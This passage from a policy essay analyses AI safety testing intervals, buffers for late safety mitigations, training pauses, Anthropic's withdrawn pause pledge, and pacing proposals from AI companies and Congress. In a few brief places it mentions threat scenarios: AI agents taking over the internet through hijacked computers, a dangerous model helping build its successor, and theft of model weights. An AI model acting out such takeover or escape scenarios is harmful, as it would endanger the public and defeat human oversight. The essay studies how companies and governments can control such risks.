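The company also has to test often enough to catch the signal. Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 included commitments on how often to test models. Those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI did not. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet, though that level could be very close.

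Early policies tied their tests to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same results from half the computing power, it doubles effective compute. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase and aimed for a safety buffer of about sixfold. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals for tests to catch improvements made after the main training run.

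In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval to six months. Its current policy relies more on periodic reports, and its two risk reports in 2026 came out six months apart. OpenAI now tests each new model against preset scores. These newer rules fit how companies now build models, since much of the improvement comes after pretraining, but they make it harder for outsiders to work out the size of the margin.

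### What a margin is worth in months

To convert a margin in effective compute into time, a planner needs the rate of growth:

months = 12 × ln(margin) / ln(growth per year)

Epoch AI roughly estimates that, before late 2025, training compute grew about fourfold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did on the earlier trend. The last column below assumes that growth in effective compute has sped up by the same factor.

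| Increase in effective compute | Old trend | 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI's first testing interval) | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic's testing interval) | 6.7 months | 3.5 months |
| Sixfold (Anthropic's first buffer) | 8.7 months | 4.6 months |

The margin is still sixfold, but it now lasts 4.6 months, about four months less than on the old trend. With the same ratios as before, that is enough time for a mitigation that the team plans to finish in about 1.8 months, if the company accepts a 10% chance of lateness. On the old trend, the margin was enough for a 3.4-month plan.

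The interval between tests also uses up part of the margin. A model may pass the warning level just after a test. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, only 1.5-fold of the original sixfold margin is left. That remainder would have lasted two months on the old trend but now lasts one month, much less than the eleven weeks METR needed for its assessment of Anthropic.

Testing on fixed dates has the opposite problem. Effective compute used to grow about 3.5-fold in six months, so testing twice a year was slightly stricter than testing at every fourfold increase. At the faster pace, it grows more than tenfold between tests. To keep the same margin, a company would have to test about every three and a half months.

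To cover the 14.9 months that the example mitigation typically takes, the warning would have to come at about 1/22 of the dangerous level of effective compute on the old trend, or 1/350 at the faster pace. A model that far below the threshold may show no sign of the dangerous ability, so there would be little to test. Capability buffers are therefore better suited to the last steps, such as retesting a filter and switching it on. A company has to start the main project much earlier, based on a forecast.

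Anthropic and OpenAI had their first filters ready after only a few months' public warning, but neither company had started from nothing.

### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

In both cases the company also acted before it was sure the model was dangerous. This creates a separate margin, which depends on how uncertain the tests are.

Suppose testers can estimate the dangerous level of effective compute to within a factor of three (one standard deviation). If the company acts once there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, it acts at about a quarter of the effective compute at which the chance reaches 50%. It therefore acts 6.8 months before the 50% point on the old trend, or 3.6 months before it at the faster pace.

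Better tests would reduce this margin, which is reasonable because a company that knows more needs less room for error. But a company could also remove the margin by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. If it waited until there was a 50% chance that it had reached a threshold, it would lose all 3.6 months without having to change any threshold or safeguard in its published policy. A policy should therefore state what probability of having reached a threshold triggers protection.

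### What can go wrong with a buffer

Work may expand to fill the time available, as it did when Buehler's students had a later deadline. Park describes a similar worry that planners are more likely to spend a reserve of money if it is in their budget. If the safety team in the example used half of its 16 months on extra features and slower work, its chance of being late would rise from 10% to 30%.

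This is a good reason not to tell the team that it has 31 months, but a weaker reason not to have the buffer, because a 30% risk is still lower than the 49% the team would face if it started 15 months ahead. In Norway's budgeting system, the agency works to a lower cost target while parliament holds a higher limit, and costs average only 4.4% above the target. A safety team could likewise work to its corrected date of about 15 months.

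Planners may also become more optimistic if they know that someone will correct their forecasts. A team that expects a 24% uplift could cut its estimate from 12 months to 9.7, and the uplift would only bring it back to 12. A company can counter this by recalculating the uplift from its latest projects, since lower estimates would produce larger overruns and a larger uplift next time. That requires several completed projects, which a new safety programme doesn't have. Until then, someone outside the team should make a separate estimate.

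A harder objection is that a company may build protections against the wrong threat. Attackers change their methods, and the most dangerous use of a model may be one nobody expected.

How much this matters depends on the cost of waste compared with the cost of lateness. Suppose a filter costs $10 million and there is a 30% chance that the company will have to throw it away. Starting early then wastes $3 million on average. It also cuts the chance of lateness from 49% to 10%, but only in the 70% of cases where the filter fits the threat, which is an overall reduction of about 27 percentage points. Starting early is worthwhile if lateness would cost more than

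$3 million / 0.27 = $11 million

The harm could be far greater than that for a filter against biological weapons. Waiting is sensible if the harm is not greater, which might be the case for a minor form of misuse.

A company can also reduce the waste by building the general parts first. Access controls, logging and secure computers are useful against many threats, while the rules for what a filter blocks can wait until the threat is clearer. HM Treasury recommends a similar approach, called real options analysis, for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse. Planners design flexibility into the project and decide how to use it when they know more.

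Commercial pressure is probably the most serious problem. A buffer looks like idle time to a manager who wants to release a model, particularly after a few projects have gone well. A company can gradually use up its whole buffer through decisions that each look sensible. Anthropic, for example, may have been right to postpone its mock secure research environment.

### Who should control the reserve

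The British government holds reserves for all its projects together, so a project typically doesn't get its own contingency. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), planners add a £66 million uplift to a £100 million project. They then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, which leaves a contingency of £36 million. The project gets the £10 million for prevention, but typically not the £36 million.

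An AI company could do the same with money, staff and computing power. The safety team would get what it needs to reduce the risk of delay, and someone else would decide when the team can use the rest. Pooling the reserves should reduce the total needed, since not every mitigation will need its reserve at the same time. Pooling would help less if a shortage of computing power delayed all the mitigations at once.

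Time is harder to hold in reserve because it passes whether or not anyone uses it. Whoever controls a time buffer needs power over the decisions that shorten it, such as moving engineers off the mitigation, bringing forward a training run that may reach the threshold, or raising the standard of evidence for acting on a warning. A company could require written approval for each of these decisions, with a record of how many months of buffer are left.

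The manager responsible for the next release shouldn't give that approval. The safety team isn't ideal either, since it may ask for more time than it needs. A board committee is more independent, but it depends on executives for information and may meet too rarely to notice small losses. One possible solution is Norway's arrangement, in which the finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the project jointly hire the outside reviewers, so the people who want the project don't choose their reviewers alone.

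An AI company's board could hire outside reviewers in the same way and give them access to the schedules for both the mitigation and the training of new models. If reviewers had only the mitigation schedule, they could confirm that the mitigation was on track for its planned date, but not that it would be ready before the model.

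## Pausing when mitigations are late

If a mitigation still isn't ready when the buffer runs out, a company can hold back a finished model or stop work on the next one. These pauses leave different risks in place.

### What each measure leaves in place

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a release | Misuse of the new model by customers | Theft of the weights, accidents inside the company, use of the model to build its successor |
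| Restrict access, including to models already on sale | Misuse by people the company hasn't vetted | All of the above, plus misuse by approved users |
| Limit internal use | Accidents inside the company, and faster research | Theft of the weights |
| Stop training | More capable models, for a while | Every risk from existing models, and research on better training methods |
| Limit the pace of the whole industry | Rivals overtaking a cautious company | Existing models, and developers outside the agreement |

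A hold is the easiest of these to carry out. But thieves can still copy an unreleased model's weights, and staff can keep using it. If the model is good at AI research, it may be helping to build a more dangerous successor during the hold. Even customers' access is hard to block completely. Some contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview during its hold.

Restricting access can also mean withdrawing a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that governments should have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A release can be reversed only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. If the developer has published the weights, users keep their copies.

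Limits on internal use address risks that a hold on release does not. Under a new Anthropic rule, which Faisal (2026) describes as a "speed limit" in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, a new model has to wait 14 days before it can help build its successors. But a company can't bar all internal use of a dangerous model, because its safety researchers need to study it.

Stopping training may gain a company little time if research continues, even though it looks like the strictest step one company can take. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Researchers can still improve their methods during a pause, and the next run benefits from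 what they find.

A long halt can also hurt safety work, because revenue from customers pays for safety researchers' salaries and computing power. If a company loses enough revenue, the mitigation it is waiting for will be delayed further.

### How long a pause should be expected to last

When a company announces a pause, people will ask when it ends. If the company answers with its safety team's latest estimate of the work remaining, it is again relying on the inside view of a team that has already misjudged the schedule once.

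Past projects give a different answer. Suppose the durations of late projects follow a power law with exponent *a*. If a project is unfinished at time *t*, the chance that it is still unfinished at a later time *u* is

(*t*/*u*)^*a*

Adding up this chance over all later times (integrating it from *t* to infinity) gives the average time still to run:

expected time remaining = *t* / (*a* − 1)

This holds only if *a* is above 1, because otherwise the average is infinite. The time *t* runs from the start of the work, not the start of the pause.

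With *a* = 2, a project that is unfinished after 12 months will take another 12 on average, and one that is unfinished after 24 months will take another 24. The expected remaining time grows because each month without a result makes it more likely that the project is one of the very late ones.

If project durations follow a thin-tailed distribution such as a bell curve, very long delays are practically impossible, so a project that is already late must be nearly finished. The next table shows the expected months remaining for a filter that the team planned to build in 10 months. The bell curve has an average of 10 months and a standard deviation of three. The lognormal has a median of 10 months and the same spread, 0.56, as in the earlier comparison with the power law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power-law exponent of about 2.3 to IT schedules.

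| Time since work began | Bell curve | Lognormal | Power law, *a* = 2.3 | Power law, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 18 months | 0.9 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 18 |
| 24 months | 0.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 | 24 |

The evidence doesn't show whether schedules follow a lognormal or a power-law distribution. Under either distribution, a filter that is two months late still needs more than six months on average.

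A few extremely long projects raise these averages, so the typical wait is shorter. With *a* = 2, half of the projects unfinished after 12 months finish within the next five months.

Now suppose the company announces a six-week pause in month 12. Under the bell curve, the filter has about a 50% chance of being finished by the time the pause ends. Under the power law with *a* = 2, the chance is about 20%, and the company would have to announce a pause of almost 15 months to raise it to 80%.

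So a pause with a fixed end date will usually end before the work does. The company then has to extend the pause or go ahead without the protection. In the typical case, a six-week pause would need three extensions. By the third, the executives would look dishonest or incompetent even if they had done nothing wrong, which makes it tempting to go ahead.

It is safer to end the pause when the mitigation passes a test the company set in advance, and to use dates only for reviews. The company also needs enough money to last well beyond the typical wait.

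These figures may be too pessimistic for a company that takes its pause seriously, because it can move engineers from capability research to the late mitigation. But they are too optimistic if the mitigation still requires research, since that research may never succeed.

### The 2023 pledge and why Anthropic withdrew it

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training, delay release, or both, whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. The policy set no end date for a pause. This was a good design for late mitigations because the company would have to wait longer if the safeguards took twice as long as planned.

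Anthropic could get out of the pledge by revising the policy, and it warned in the text that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had suggested an escape clause in 2023. The clause would let a company keep scaling if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, but the company would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

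When Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, it said that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, stronger models are available.

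Anthropic had also hoped governments would act when models crossed a threshold, but governments had become more interested in competitiveness. And one company might be unable to build the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable states, alone. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

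Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes a stronger version of the argument about competitors. He says some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause by it as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thinks governments are more likely to listen to a call for a slowdown from a company that is winning. Anthropic took a similar position in June. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

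Anthropic replaced the pledge with its two promises to delay, which depend on competitors. Karnofsky thinks these promises signal the company's intentions but don't solve the coordination problem, and that neither their benefits nor their drawbacks are large. A stricter promise, such as pausing unless it had evidence about a rival, could force Anthropic into a sacrifice that nobody thought useful.

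If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, the new policy also requires it to publish how its capabilities and protections compare with those of its competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Karnofsky's case against hard deadlines

Karnofsky also argues that the pledge was making safety work worse. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing for years or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much like a pause.

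A deadline that nobody can meet doesn't create urgency. According to Karnofsky, teams could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon. The earlier push to make filters resist jailbreaks had gone much better, because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached that level of protection without the policy.

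The old ASL-3 security goal was less clear. Some staff thought it meant preventing even skilled employees who were allowed to use the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as an easier goal, which he thinks the company could have met without some of its most demanding work. He worries that the focus on weight theft took effort away from many ordinary security improvements.

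The pledge also put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the line and that mitigations were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

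Missing a Roadmap goal has milder consequences. It is publicly embarrassing, it annoys leaders, and the people responsible may get worse performance reviews. Karnofsky expects this to be enough in most cases, because the old policy worked mainly by making a goal public and getting leaders to support it. He admits he can't be sure.

### What the critics answer

Many critics believe companies will do the wrong thing when it matters, so they want companies' promises to leave as little room for interpretation as possible. Karnofsky thinks this is fair up to a point, but that rigid promises can commit a company to actions that turn out not to help.

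Some critics think Anthropic should have kept the pledge until it needed the escape clause. The company would then have had to admit publicly that it was going ahead unsafely, which might have alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky thinks hardly anyone would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. But they could learn the same thing from Anthropic dropping the pledge because it was about to become inconvenient.

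*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions the benefit of staying in front. Anthropic argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that it also makes them race faster, and considers Anthropic's practices "still woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example to some extent. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing than the argument from competitors suggests.

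Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments has some support. In November 2026, less than nine months after the change, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research while important mitigations were still unfinished. It may have found this easier to admit because it no longer had to stop training as a result.

However, the distortion continued after the penalty was removed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic wrote that report six months after dropping the pledge. A company has other reasons to play down its risks, such as its reputation and, in Anthropic's case, an upcoming sale of shares.

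Pressure on the people who assess risk is also a reason to give the decision to someone else. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. This wouldn't have helped if the safeguards were impossible, but it would have relieved much of the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic eventually delayed some training. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than it had reached, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

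Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the online forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the delay, since it should make the mitigations arrive sooner.

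Faisal reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Past projects suggest that an extension is likely. The Roadmap's broad list of security improvements isn't due until 1 July 2027, so if the new standard depended on them, the delay would last more than seven months.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a mitigation is unfinished after 12 months and the power law with *a* = 2 applies, a company that leads its rivals by three months has a 36% chance of finishing before they catch up. If all the American companies waited together, with a lead of six to 12 months over China, the chance would be between 56% and 75%. This is the best argument for limiting the whole industry, though there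 would still be a 25% to 44% chance that the mitigation was unfinished when China caught up.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

By autumn 2026, several people were calling for companies to "pace" AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because a country that stops and later resumes may end up worse off, but he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. When mitigations are late, it matters most whether the limit stays in place until they are ready or expires on schedule.

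In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that something like the Hugging Face break-in could happen again with stronger models. He wrote that in six to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

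His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators about the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and protect their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so. In principle, this allows for late mitigations. He expects even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but the plan sets no rule for what happens if the work takes longer.

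Anthropic has started on the first step, and an accord announced by the White House recommends similar measures for the industry. The second step still needs government support, partly because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. The third needs foreign governments to agree.

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated how much such waiting periods would delay two milestones.

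| Waiting period | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's current experiment | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row is also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

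A 12-month safety project that overruns by 24% finishes almost three months late, so the longer waiting period would not quite cover an ordinary overrun at the first milestone. The waiting period also ends on schedule, whether or not the safeguards are ready, unless a regulator extends it.

Amodei's last principle is better suited to delays. Under it, the government could block training or use of models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security caught up. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but doubts that this would avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing risk is too immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow progress without requiring anyone to decide whether a model was safe, but it wouldn't stop progress if a mitigation was very late.

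They also disagree about a full pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

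### OpenAI's capability limits

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

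OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring the steps by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan explains that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

This would work well when mitigations are late, because the limit has no expiry date. If the monitoring took three years instead of one, the company would stay below the limit for three years. This is essentially the old if-then commitment with a measure that competitors share, so a company would still be tempted to move the limit or declare the milestone reached. Anthropic's experience suggests that the temptation would be strongest when the safeguards were furthest behind.

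Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing, and published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. But apart from what loss leaves out, he sees two problems with using it as a limit. Companies could easily game the limit, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, overall capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those companies, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

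Even slowing progress to half speed would help a safety team. In the earlier example, a 12-month plan with a typical overrun had a 49% chance of being late for a threshold 15 months away. At 52% of the speed, the threshold would arrive after 29 months, and the chance would fall to 12%, or between 3% and 30% across Ivanov's range. But a cap like this only slows progress, so if the mitigation took four years, models would probably reach the dangerous ability before it was ready, while staying below the agreed limit.

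Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company estimate how fast it could safely advance with its current safety processes and promise not to go faster. If better monitoring came late, the company would have to keep to the lower speed until it arrived. Forethought makes an exception for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, which is the same problem that undid Anthropic's pledge.

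### The bills in Congress

Only a law could remove that exception for every American company at once. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the main proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both bills would let the government block dangerous models.

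If safeguards against misuse by customers are late, an approval rule lets a regulator withhold approval until they work. By itself, though, the rule only delays release, so it doesn't address theft or internal use. The power to block dangerous models could help with those risks, but only if officials learn about a model before its release. The SAFE AI Act would make that more likely by placing evaluators inside the companies. The Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could also allow more time to finish late mitigations, if officials were allowed to adjust the limits when the work fell behind schedule.

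Neither bill was law on 4 December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Congress would have to start again on any bill it hadn't passed by the end of its term in early January. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 1.9 times the old trend, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in about 34 months at the old pace.
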